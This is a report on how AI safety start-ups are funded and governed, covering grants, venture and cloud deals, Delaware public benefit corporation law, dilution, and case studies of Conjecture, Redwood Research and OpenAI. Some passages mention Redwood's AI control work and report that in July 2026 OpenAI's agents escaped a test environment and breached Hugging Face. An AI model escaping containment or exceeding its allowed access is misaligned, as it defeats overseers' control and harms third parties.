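# Funding, corporate structure and rapid growth at AI safety start-ups

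## How a safety start-up is funded and controlled

A safety start-up is a young company or nonprofit whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Some only study other companies' models or test them for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic also train some of the most capable models, which makes them frontier labs as well.

Salaries and computing power cost far more than most founders can cover, so outsiders provide the money, usually in return for shares, votes, a board seat, a cut of revenue, or the freedom to stop funding. This mix of money and rights is the organisation's capital structure. It does not have to match voting control, which is the power to decide shareholder votes and elect directors. A person can control a company while owning a small part of it, and even a large stake may carry no votes.

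Critics suspect that a safety start-up's funding and the rights that come with it eventually change its safety work. Testing this requires knowing who has which powers over the company.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

A grant is the simplest arrangement. A foundation pays for a project or for a year or two of salaries, and takes no shares and no vote. It still has considerable power because it decides whether to give another grant, and few foundations fund this work on a large scale. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, while the next largest funder with a figure for that year gave $60 million. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit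 that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An organisation like this would find it hard to do without its main funder. Funders also act on more than research results. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because it objected to his public statements, and the donors behind the fund declined to pay what remained.

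Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for many times the price. They usually hold preferred stock, which carries special rights, while founders and employees hold common stock. Each class may elect its own directors. Unlike a foundation, a venture fund eventually needs a sale of the company or a stock market listing to get its money out.

A strategic investor also supplies the company or buys from it. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition regulator, examined three such deals: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The investments were $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion respectively, according to press reports and company statements. Much of the money returns to the investors, a pattern the staff call "circular spending". Anthropic committed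 to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's. Circular spending lowers the investor's risk, and one cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could use or resell the computing capacity.

The same FTC report describes agreements that gave cloud partners a share of revenue, the right to be consulted and advance notice of important decisions. One agreement in effect stopped the AI developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model reached the partner's cloud. Partners can hold such rights without a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, so any leverage they had came from contracts and the cost of moving to another supplier. The FTC anonymised many of the terms, and the companies' documents run only to September 2024, so it is often unclear which company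 accepted which terms.

Investors can also influence a company's structure without outvoting anyone, by attaching a condition to their money. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 that would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company.

Revenue seems to be the source of funding that gives outsiders the least control, since customers get a product but no say in governance. A company that can support itself through sales can refuse an investor's terms. But it still has to make what customers will buy, which may not be the safety research its founders set out to do.

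The last step is a public share sale, which lets anyone with a brokerage account invest and lets early investors and staff cash out. Ebrahim expects a listing to increase the pressure for profit at OpenAI. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains this pressure with a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In this theory, each small shareholder's vote counts for so little that even one who would prefer a more responsible company will sell to a bidder promising higher profits. Boards anticipate this and pursue the higher profits themselves to deter bidders.

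### Who decides, and for whom

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law divides power among three groups. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on some major transactions. Directors oversee the business, set its long-term plans, and hire and fire the executives, who run it from day to day. A shareholder with 60% of the votes therefore cannot order an engineer to skip a safety test, but can replace the directors, who can then hire a new chief executive, who can cancel the test.

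Directors of an ordinary corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides this duty into loyalty, which forbids directors from putting their own interests first, and care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out to be unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care.

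This gives an ordinary board more room for caution than people often assume. Directors who delay a product for further testing can argue that an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, accept that safety-minded managers have this leeway, but object that where safety and profit really conflict, Delaware's norm and much business custom favour returns to shareholders.

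A nonprofit has no shareholders. It must put any surplus back into its work, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty. Raising capital is harder for a nonprofit because it has no shares to sell. OpenAI's early solution was a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a second weakness in the nonprofit form, which is that the board typically picks its own successors, so there are no shareholders to vote it out if it strays from its purpose.

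The public benefit corporation (PBC), a compromise that Delaware introduced in 2013, is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic was founded as a PBC, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

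Enforcement is the weak point. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would therefore need $10 billion of stock, but after a listing they would need only $2 million. A public share sale brings pressure, but it also widens the group that could sue over the mission.

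Stockholders who challenged the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in court over such a decision would probably lose, because the statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its own rules require it to publish the report.

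The first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026 in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, which Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues summarise in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC was short of money, and two existing investors offered finance on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. An independent committee of the board accepted, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, but the court held that PBC directors do not have to pursue price alone. It dismissed the claims, partly because the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of the deal and not how the committee balanced the other interests. *Delaware Chancery* (Ervine, 2026) reports that one law firm calls the statutory protection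 for PBC directors a "statutory business judgment rule".

The ruling allows a safety start-up's board to turn down the highest bidder because it distrusts the bidder's attitude to safety. A board can also claim this protection if it runs out of cash and hands the company to its financiers.

### How founders lose a majority

Founders usually give up control gradually, through dilution. Each time the company issues new shares to an investor, every existing holder's percentage shrinks, even though none of them has sold any shares.

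A hypothetical company has 10,000 shares, each with one vote, after its first funding round. The founders hold 6,700 of them, or 67%. In each of two further rounds, the company issues enough new shares to give the new investors 20% of the enlarged company. This requires 2,500 shares in the second round (20% of 12,500) and 3,125 in the third.

| | Total shares | Founders | First-round investors | Second-round investors | Third-round investors |
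|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 10,000 | 67.0% | 33.0% | – | – |
| After round 2 | 12,500 | 53.6% | 26.4% | 20.0% | – |
| After round 3 | 15,625 | 42.9% | 21.1% | 16.0% | 20.0% |

Each funding round multiplies the founders' share by 0.8, and they lose their majority in the third. To keep it, they would have needed more than 78.1% after the first round, since 78.1% × 0.8 × 0.8 is 50%. With 42.9%, they can no longer win a vote alone, but they still win if at least one of the three investor groups sides with them.

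Real founders tend to reach this point sooner. Carta's *Selling 50 Percent by End of Seed Round Is Not Insane* gives 20% as the usual share sold in a seed round, an early sale of shares, with another 10–12% set aside for employees. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026*, which draws on rounds from 2021 to 2025, the median founding team keeps 56% after the seed round and 36% after the next round, Series A. AI founders keep somewhat more than others, with 27.3% against 21.8% at Series B. These figures are shares of ownership, and founders' share of the votes can differ.

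Special share classes allow voting power to differ from ownership. If each founder's share in the example carried ten votes, the founders would hold 67,000 of 75,925 votes after the third round, or 88%, while still owning 42.9% of the company. Selling only non-voting shares in the later rounds would have kept their share of the votes at 67%. A company can also create a class solely to choose directors, as Anthropic did for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. These arrangements protect against being outvoted, but they don't remove the leverage created by a cloud contract or held by an investor who makes the next billion conditional on a change of structure.

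### What would count as evidence

The most common worry is that investors steer research towards what sells. If they do, a company's research topics should move towards its products after it takes investment, and further than at similar grant-funded groups. The company should also tend not to publish findings that reflect badly on its products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may have this effect. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a nonprofit said that companies have business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust". Both sources give reason to suspect investor influence, but neither documents a case of it. A dated change of agenda, an investor's written request or a suppressed paper would be much stronger evidence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces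 industry money through authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. A similar count could follow a start-up's topics over time, though it would miss whatever the company never published. Even a shift that follows investment may not be caused by the investors, because founders who already want to build products will look for investors who like products. Foundations also steer start-ups; Coefficient, for example, circulates a list of the organisations it would like founders to start.

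Another claim is that formal safeguards fail when they conflict with commercial interests. Years of untroubled compliance are weak evidence against this, because the claim can be tested only when keeping a safeguard would delay a launch, lose a deal or drive away valuable staff. Loosening a rule shortly before it would have applied supports the claim, while holding back a product at real expense is evidence against it. Israel described an everyday version of this conflict to TIME, saying that time in the market with the best model is worth money, while time spent testing the model before release is valuable for safety. Outsiders could in principle track the number of days between the end of training and launch. The best-known test so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft,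 venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity (superstakeholders, in the Harvard chapter's term). Companies also revise rules for good reasons, so it helps to know whether the stated reason came before the commercial pressure.

Another concern is that hiring ahead of results lowers the quality of research and makes it hard to change direction. A start-up with $10 million that spends $250,000 per person per year can employ ten people for four years or forty people for one. The larger team must show something an investor will pay for within months, and dropping a line of research may mean dismissing the people hired for it. One could test this concern by comparing headcounts with the dates of first results, asking outside researchers what they think of the work, and measuring the time between the founders' first doubts and their change of course. Founders' post-mortems are also useful,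 but a company that grew fast and failed may just have had a bad idea.

The counterargument to all three is that revenue and capital make more safety work possible. The amounts raised support this. Anthropic raised about $7 billion in the year to May 2024, according to TIME, many times what Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025. Anthropic also holds that good safety research requires studying world-leading models, which grants on Coefficient's scale could not pay for. Published safety results that outsiders could not have produced strengthen the argument, but it is weaker if almost all the extra money goes into building and selling models. Both sides can cite spending figures, because safety spending can rise while its share of the total falls. If a company's total spending grows fortyfold while safety falls from 20% of it to 5%, safety spending still rises tenfold.

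A safety group funded by grants rather than investment can still depend on AI companies, as Redwood does for access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Grant money paid for Redwood's part in the work, but the researchers needed OpenAI's permission to do it. Grants may soon depend on AI companies too. TNW reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A fall in those share prices would then leave both the grant-funded groups and the labs they examine with less money.

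## Conjecture and Redwood Research: hiring before results

Conjecture and Redwood Research both started in 2021, recruited from the same small community and hired quickly before either had a research result that convinced many outsiders. Conjecture, a London company, took money from investors, while Redwood, a Californian nonprofit, relied on grants, so investors cannot fully explain any problem the two labs shared. In 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega criticised both labs in a series of online posts, beginning with *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Redwood Research* in March and continuing with *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture* in June.

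Omega set out to cover organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, so the series contains no small, slow-growing lab for comparison. The critics are also hard to assess. Omega described the people behind the Conjecture post as a technical safety researcher with over four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, a movement whose donors and members fund and staff much of AI safety. They withheld their names for professional reasons and warned readers not to assume they had nothing to gain. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, by another forum user, describes anonymous demands to halt an organisation's hiring and funding as "a very obvious vector for abuse". Omega, however, sent each lab a draft before publishing, and both answered.

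### Conjecture's money and control

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an open research collective that Leahy had co-founded in 2020 to build large language models and release them for anyone to study. They started a company partly because EleutherAI's lack of organisation had frustrated them.

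EleutherAI's backers had mostly wanted access to powerful models. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the collective computing power, then used its models to sell a text-generation service. Emad Mostaque recruited much of Stability AI's early team from EleutherAI's chat server. Stability AI raised $100 million and became known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Omega guessed that the wish to please sponsors had limited EleutherAI's safety work, though they had no direct evidence and acknowledged that safety researchers had made good use of its free models. They worried that Leahy was repeating the approach at Conjecture by growing first and relying on backers with goals other than safety.

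In an interview after the launch, Leahy said he chose to form a company because sales would make the organisation more durable and because companies find it easier to hire. He expected existing language models to support plenty of dull but profitable business software, so Conjecture could earn money without training anything more powerful than its competitors had. He also wanted to grow fast. He thought AI as capable as people might arrive within five years, and that even a 30% chance of this was enough to act on. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said, meaning that many teams should try different approaches at once.

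The launch announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup* (2022), listed investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022. It grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, most of whom joined in 2022. Omega took the headcount from LinkedIn and estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Conjecture's first product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, came out in early 2023.

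As Omega understood it, the founders held most of the votes and investors owned about a third of the company. The investors therefore could not have outvoted the founders, and any pressure from them would have come through the prospect of the next funding round.

Conjecture's main formal safeguard was a policy on dangerous information. Projects stayed secret by default, staff knew only what they needed for their own work, and Leahy alone had access to everything. He compared this to wearing a seat belt, because he expected to publish most of the research but thought a team studying how models work might stumble on a way to make them much stronger. The secrecy made it hard for employees to notice if the company was drifting from its purpose. Omega also pointed out that the policy had no legal force, and that either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

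### The case against growing early

As Omega understood it, Conjecture reasoned that its results, though modest in absolute terms, were good for such a young organisation, and that a larger team would improve them by testing more ideas and getting more feedback.

Omega disagreed with both parts. They thought all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper. One of Conjecture's best-known posts described language models as simulators that can imitate many kinds of characters. Omega found the idea useful for newcomers, but thought most specialists already held a similar view, and saw no evidence for the post's more ambitious claims. On this view, Conjecture had hired about 20 people before it had a research direction worth expanding.

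They also doubted that more people would find one. A software start-up learns within weeks whether customers will pay, but an alignment team can work for a year without knowing whether its approach will help with future AI. With more staff, the team can try more ideas, but it may still not know which ones were good.

The extra staff also need managing. Conjecture's leaders had little experience of running research, although Alfour had run a software firm with more than 30 employees. Every new junior researcher took up time from the few experienced people. Once a team forms around a project, its members have reasons to defend it, even though a young lab will probably need to abandon several projects. Omega advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction that others in the field found exciting, and perhaps to shrink first.

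Conjecture's history gives this argument mixed support. In November 2022, about eight months after starting its first research agenda, the company moved from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike, bounded steps. Its size did not prevent this change, but many of its interpretability researchers left afterwards, so Conjecture lost much of a team it had only just assembled. Growing early led more to wasted hiring than to the inability to change direction that Omega feared.

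Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing company Apollo Research, objected that Omega had judged Conjecture by the wrong measure. Conjecture was doing hits-based research, in which a team tries many unlikely ideas and hopes that one succeeds spectacularly, so the early output of even a very good team may look poor. Hobbhahn preferred to judge how the team worked. Conjecture had found its first large project too slow, so it switched to sprints of about two weeks and published the results as preliminary. He also thought only about eight people had contributed to the public research, so it was unfair to divide the output by 22.

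Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, asked how a funder could act on this, since any group can describe its research as hits-based. A supporter of Conjecture would have to give specific reasons to expect a hit from this team, which critics could then examine. Omega added that the cost of the misses had to count too, and that $10 million and 20 people was a lot to support on speculation. They contrasted Conjecture with the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, which had three people and a leader, Paul Christiano, whose earlier results were well known.

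Hobbhahn gave one specific reason. He said a few people at Conjecture had produced work on sparse autoencoders in about two weeks, and that it had persuaded independent researchers he knew to change direction. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, later became a standard interpretability tool, so Omega probably undervalued that work. But one success by a few people in two weeks is weak support for employing 22. Leahy could answer that nobody knew beforehand which people would succeed.

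The two commenters also argued about Omega's advice that most people should work elsewhere. Hobbhahn first said that such public advice needed an extremely high standard of evidence. Shah replied that people recommend employers on almost no evidence and nobody complains. Hobbhahn then agreed that warnings should not require stronger evidence than endorsements, though he still thought both needed caveats and that Omega should have worded the warning differently.

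### Would investors push Conjecture towards larger models?

Omega also argued that Conjecture would need a product that could make a profit to raise more money, because most of its investors, as far as Omega knew, had little interest in alignment. Its planned products ran on language models, and a successful one would encourage other investors to fund language models generally. Success would also attract competitors, who could copy the product and run it on a stronger model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to rent the stronger model too, which would help pay for a frontier lab's research, or train such a model itself.

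Each step is plausible, but Omega could document only the first ones and was forecasting the rest. Conjecture had investors and a product, and about a third of its staff worked on products. Leahy had described his plan to sell products before Omega wrote, so it is hard to attribute the product work to investors' demands.

According to Omega, Conjecture next tried to raise a further round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could concentrate on alignment research. It largely failed and turned more towards venture capital. If this is right, a shortage of mission-minded investors drove Conjecture towards products at least as much as its existing investors did.

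Conjecture's executives rejected the whole diagnosis. They said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because their leaders had always wanted to, and that market pressure had little to do with it. They argued that anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban on superintelligence. They called Omega's post a "hit piece", but agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this in public. Omega answered that the danger posed by larger labs did not remove its concerns about Conjecture. It also considered Conjecture's contribution to the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

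The argument that investors distort research depends heavily on what these particular investors wanted, and Hobbhahn thought Omega was guessing about that. Current and former staff had told him that Leahy spoke openly to investors about the risk of human extinction, and that the investors were fairly sympathetic by the standards of venture capital. Many were individuals investing their own money, who are free to care about more than returns. Omega replied that Friedman had publicly expressed scepticism about AI safety. Shah thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profit without evidence to the contrary, but he concluded that both positions were reasonable.

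At least one backer gave safety as a reason for investing. Plural, Ian Hogarth's investment firm, explained his interest in Conjecture by calling alignment "a major unsolved challenge". Plural may also have wanted a return, but its explanation shows that Omega's description did not fit every investor.

### Which accusations outsiders could check

Outsiders could check much of the critique, including what it said about the published research, the product, the secrecy policy and approximate headcount. They could also check an old mistake that Omega held against Leahy. As an undergraduate in 2019, he claimed to have reproduced GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, but his largest version performed worse than OpenAI's smallest. Leahy later admitted publicly that his measurements were faulty and that he had mixed test data into the training data. Omega treated the episode as a sign of carelessness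 that had persisted, but a reader could equally see it as a student's error that he openly corrected.

The more serious accusations rested on confidential sources. Omega wrote that several people, who had spoken either directly to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations, said the company presented itself to investors as much more focused on products than it did to effective altruists. Omega also reported complaints that Conjecture exaggerated its standing when dealing with government officials. Hobbhahn's sources contradicted the claim about investors, and neither side could publish what its sources had said. Both accounts may be partly true. Omega alleged only that Leahy's pitch left the impression that products came first, not that he concealed his safety aims, and he may have stressed different things to different people.

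If the accusation against Conjecture is correct, it shows a problem with raising money from two groups with different aims. A company that does so has a reason to tell each group what it hopes to hear, and one of them will eventually be disappointed. A lab funded only by grants has less temptation to do this because its funders mostly want the same thing. But the evidence for the accusation is too weak to conclude much from.

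Conjecture also complained that most of the post came from private discussions in August 2022 with the team at FTX's charitable fund and about 15 regrantors, people the fund had authorised to recommend grants. Omega replied that over 90% came from public information and their own impressions, and that the allegations about how Conjecture presented itself came from elsewhere. Omega removed two details that might have come from the August discussions.

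### Springing governance

Omega recommended that Conjecture adopt springing governance, a charter rule that moves voting control to an independent board when a set trigger occurs. Founders and investors would keep their financial stakes but lose the votes attached to them. Omega suggested tying the trigger to the total amount invested, the company's valuation, or signs that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was close.

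Suppose the charter sets the trigger at a valuation of $500 million. The founders run the company as they like while it is small, when quick decisions are useful and it can do little damage. When a funding round first values the company above that, the votes pass to outsiders who own no shares, ideally before the company has spent much of the new money on computing power.

A financial trigger is easy to verify, but it may go off at the wrong time. A lab could make a dangerous discovery while its shares were still cheap, and founders who wanted to keep control could stay below the limit by borrowing money instead of selling shares. A trigger based on what AI can do would track the real concern more closely, but people could argue for months about whether it had been met, and the founders who stood to lose power would have the best information.

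Owners who can change a company's charter can also delete a springing governance rule before it takes effect. A British company normally needs 75% of the votes cast to change its articles of association, which serve as its charter. If the investors' third of Conjecture carried a third of the votes, the founders could not have adopted such a rule, or repealed it later, without some investors' agreement. But founders and investors together could repeal it at any time, and would have most reason to do so just before it was due to take effect. A stronger version would give an outside body a veto over changes to the rule from the start.

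Springing governance could stop the founders from pursuing profit at the mission's expense, but the new board would inherit the payroll and the cloud bills. If only investors could pay them, the board would have to bargain with those investors much as the founders had. The arrangement would still have been harder to undo than the secrecy policy, which Leahy could cancel by himself.

### Redwood's growth on grants

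Redwood had no investors to satisfy. By early 2023 it had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The first $10 million arrived in 2021, when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. According to Omega, about two thirds of the total paid for Redwood's own work, and the rest paid for running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations.

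In its first large project, Redwood tried to build a language model that would never continue a story by having someone get injured. The researchers used adversarial training, searching for inputs that made the model fail and then training it on those failures. They hoped to show that a model could avoid a hard-to-define bad outcome with extremely high reliability. They fell well short, and even randomly chosen prompts produced failures.

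Omega thought this outcome was predictable because researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make image-recognition systems resist deliberate attacks, with limited success. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that his team had read that literature and consulted experts before starting. Thomas could defeat a comparable model from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but he needed special tools to defeat Redwood's system.

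Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, thought the team chose its problem well but worked slowly. It spent several months on follow-up experiments that it should have abandoned after one or two. Some of the delay came from not knowing earlier research, and the team was stuck for a few weeks on a difficulty that specialists already knew about. His account supports Omega's complaint that Redwood had too few senior researchers. Its most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega compared to having just finished a doctorate. Steinhardt disagreed with Omega about Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, whom he considered as good as a research scientist at a top university. Some of Omega's contributors revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this.

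Redwood then moved to interpretability, and by early 2023 it was preparing to drop most of that work too. It had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for one programme to apply its interpretability methods, and Omega had heard that many of them were not supervised enough. The research team, including people on work trials, had shrunk from a peak of 15 to ten. About ten people had been laid off or had resigned.

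| | Conjecture | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | About $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors | $20 million from one foundation in 2021–22 |
| Staff | 4 in late 2021, at least 22 by mid-2023 | Up to 15 researchers, then 10 by March 2023 |
| Control | Founders held most votes | Nonprofit board that included a co-chief executive of the main funder |
| Change of direction | Left interpretability for cognitive emulation | Left adversarial training for interpretability, then began to leave that |
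| Effect on staff | Many interpretability researchers left | About ten departures, some through layoffs |

Omega also thought Redwood's output was poor for the money. They calculated that Redwood received 3.5 times as much a year as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley with an annual budget of about $3 million, without producing 3.5 times as much. That ratio appears to include the money for Constellation. Thomas objected to counting the office's share when judging research, and without it Redwood's $6.6 million a year was about 2.2 times the Berkeley group's budget. Salaries explain much of the remaining difference. Redwood paid junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000, while a comparable academic researcher in the area earned $40,000 to $50,000. Omega accepted that the two groups had similar numbers of people working on extreme risks, so the gap in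 output was much smaller per researcher than per dollar.

Thomas conceded that trying to scale too quickly was Redwood's most important error, and said it happened because the lab lacked a clear idea of what kind of research it should produce. He also regretted its part in "people who've worked here having an unexpectedly bad experience". His comments give some public support to Omega's confidential reports of burnout, stressful work trials of up to four months and dismissals with little warning.

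The pressure to grow came from inside Redwood. Thomas had earlier estimated that about 100 people worked on alignment aimed at extreme risks, and imagined a field of 1,000, half of them in specialised organisations like his. He feared that waiting for a clear research plan before hiring would slow learning and deny people a chance to contribute. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy warned him more than once about hiring without such a plan, and Thomas later wrote that he had been wrong.

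Redwood's funder, Open Philanthropy, therefore saw the problem, but its money made the growth possible. Omega suspected that personal ties had weakened the foundation's scrutiny. One of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's small board, another board member was married to one of its grantmakers, and many of its staff worked in Redwood's office. A commenter replied that a large funder should have a board seat so that it can supervise how its money is spent. Both views can be right, because close contact helps a funder supervise a lab but also makes it harder to refuse the lab money.

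These ties may also have affected what Redwood published. Omega noted that Open Philanthropy could learn about the research in person, so Redwood had little need to write it up for outside evaluators. Redwood also had other reasons not to publish, such as the time that writing takes. Much of the research never appeared publicly, so other potential funders had less information for judging the work.

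Redwood had no investors, yet it too hired early, had inexperienced managers and changed direction abruptly. Conjecture also had a product team, needed to appeal to two kinds of backer and faced the risk of commercial competition. Redwood's particular weakness was that it depended on one foundation, with which it had close personal ties.

### What FTX's collapse did to the labs

A lab can also lose grant funding for reasons unrelated to its work. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying grants. Redwood lost $6.6 million that the fund had awarded but not yet paid, according to Omega. Redwood spent roughly that much on its own operations in a year. A lab that had hired in expectation of the money would have had to find other funding or dismiss staff.

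Conjecture was also linked to FTX, through Bankman-Fried's investment and its own talks with the Future Fund's team. Investors usually cannot reclaim money they have paid for shares if their own business fails, so Conjecture, at least in principle, kept what it had raised. FTX's collapse mainly removed a possible source of future money. FTX had also invested in Anthropic, and that stake later became valuable to FTX's creditors.

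A grant-funded group can run out of money without any such scandal. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine-learning specialists to work on safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. *Arkose is closing* reports that the organisation was shutting for lack of funding, and that 78% of the specialists said the first call had accelerated their involvement.

### Early hiring at ordinary start-ups

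Omega's warning about growth drew on the standard start-up advice to stay small until customers clearly want the product. Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim tested a version of this advice in *When Do Startups Scale?* (2024), using 6.3 million job postings from 38,217 American start-ups. They treated a company as starting to scale when it first advertised for managers or sales staff. Companies that did so within a year of their founding were 20–40% more likely to fail. For example, if 30% of the companies that waited longer failed, 36–42% of the early ones would.

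Lee and Kim did not assign companies to hire early or late, so part of the difference may come from the kind of founder who hires early. Their measure also fits safety labs imperfectly, because Conjecture and Redwood mostly hired researchers. And a lab with a patient funder can survive for years while producing little, so it may fail without ever closing.

Still, the likely mechanism also applies to alignment labs. Early hiring commits a company to an idea before it has tested the idea, and Omega's point about weak feedback implies that alignment labs need longer to test theirs. Leahy's belief that powerful AI might arrive within five years is a reason to hire early despite the higher risk of failure, since a lab that waits three years for a good direction may have little time left to use it. But short timelines do not make the extra staff more productive, and Thomas, who had also favoured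 rapid growth, concluded that it had lowered Redwood's output.

### The two labs by 2026

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for laws against developing superintelligence. Rocketlist's *Conjecture*, an undated job directory entry, lists 18 employees and $25 million raised. If those figures are roughly right, Conjecture raised more money after 2022 but did not keep growing.

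Omega had predicted that Conjecture's products might stall and that it might then turn to training larger language models. There is no public sign that Conjecture became a frontier lab, and Rocketlist still describes it as working on cognitive emulation. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, which was conditional and had no date. Omega's doubts about cognitive emulation seem better supported, since the approach has not become a common way to build AI.

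Omega also feared that Leahy's outreach to politicians would seem alarmist and damage the field's credibility. The 2026 assessment *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* suggests otherwise. It credits ControlAI with leading two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons, and rates further funding as highly cost-effective for people who take extinction risk seriously. But it covers ControlAI's work in Britain, while Leahy runs the American side. A count of supportive politicians would also miss any who were put off.

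Omega was right to be "cautiously optimistic" about Redwood's future, as the lab recovered. Shlegeris later became chief executive and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, said that the early adversarial-training project "went kind of surprisingly badly". The lab moved to AI control, which deals with untrustworthy AI systems and is still its focus. The $36.6 million grant it received in 2025 is only moderate evidence of quality, because the money came from the foundation whose judgement Omega had questioned. OpenAI's decision to let Redwood's chief scientist investigate its escaped agents in 2026 is stronger evidence, since OpenAI had no such history with the lab.

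## OpenAI: a nonprofit board against investors and staff

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit company in 2019 and turned that company into a public benefit corporation in 2025, each time to raise money it could not get under the previous structure. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### From donations to a capped profit

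The founders, who included Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, planned to publish their research and let anyone use it for free. They hoped donations would cover the cost, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein note the lab did not raise enough. Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk also wanted control. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk repeatedly tried to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. Sutskever, then the lab's chief scientist, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit and Sutskever had kept a financial interest in OpenAI, so neither was a neutral witness. If they are right, a large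 donor pressed for control much as an investor might. Musk left the board in February 2018 and withdrew his support.

By then the lab's plans had become far more expensive. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned and would need billions of dollars. It also wanted to offer staff equity, as start-ups do. It therefore created a capped-profit company, which limits how much investors can earn and passes any excess to the nonprofit.

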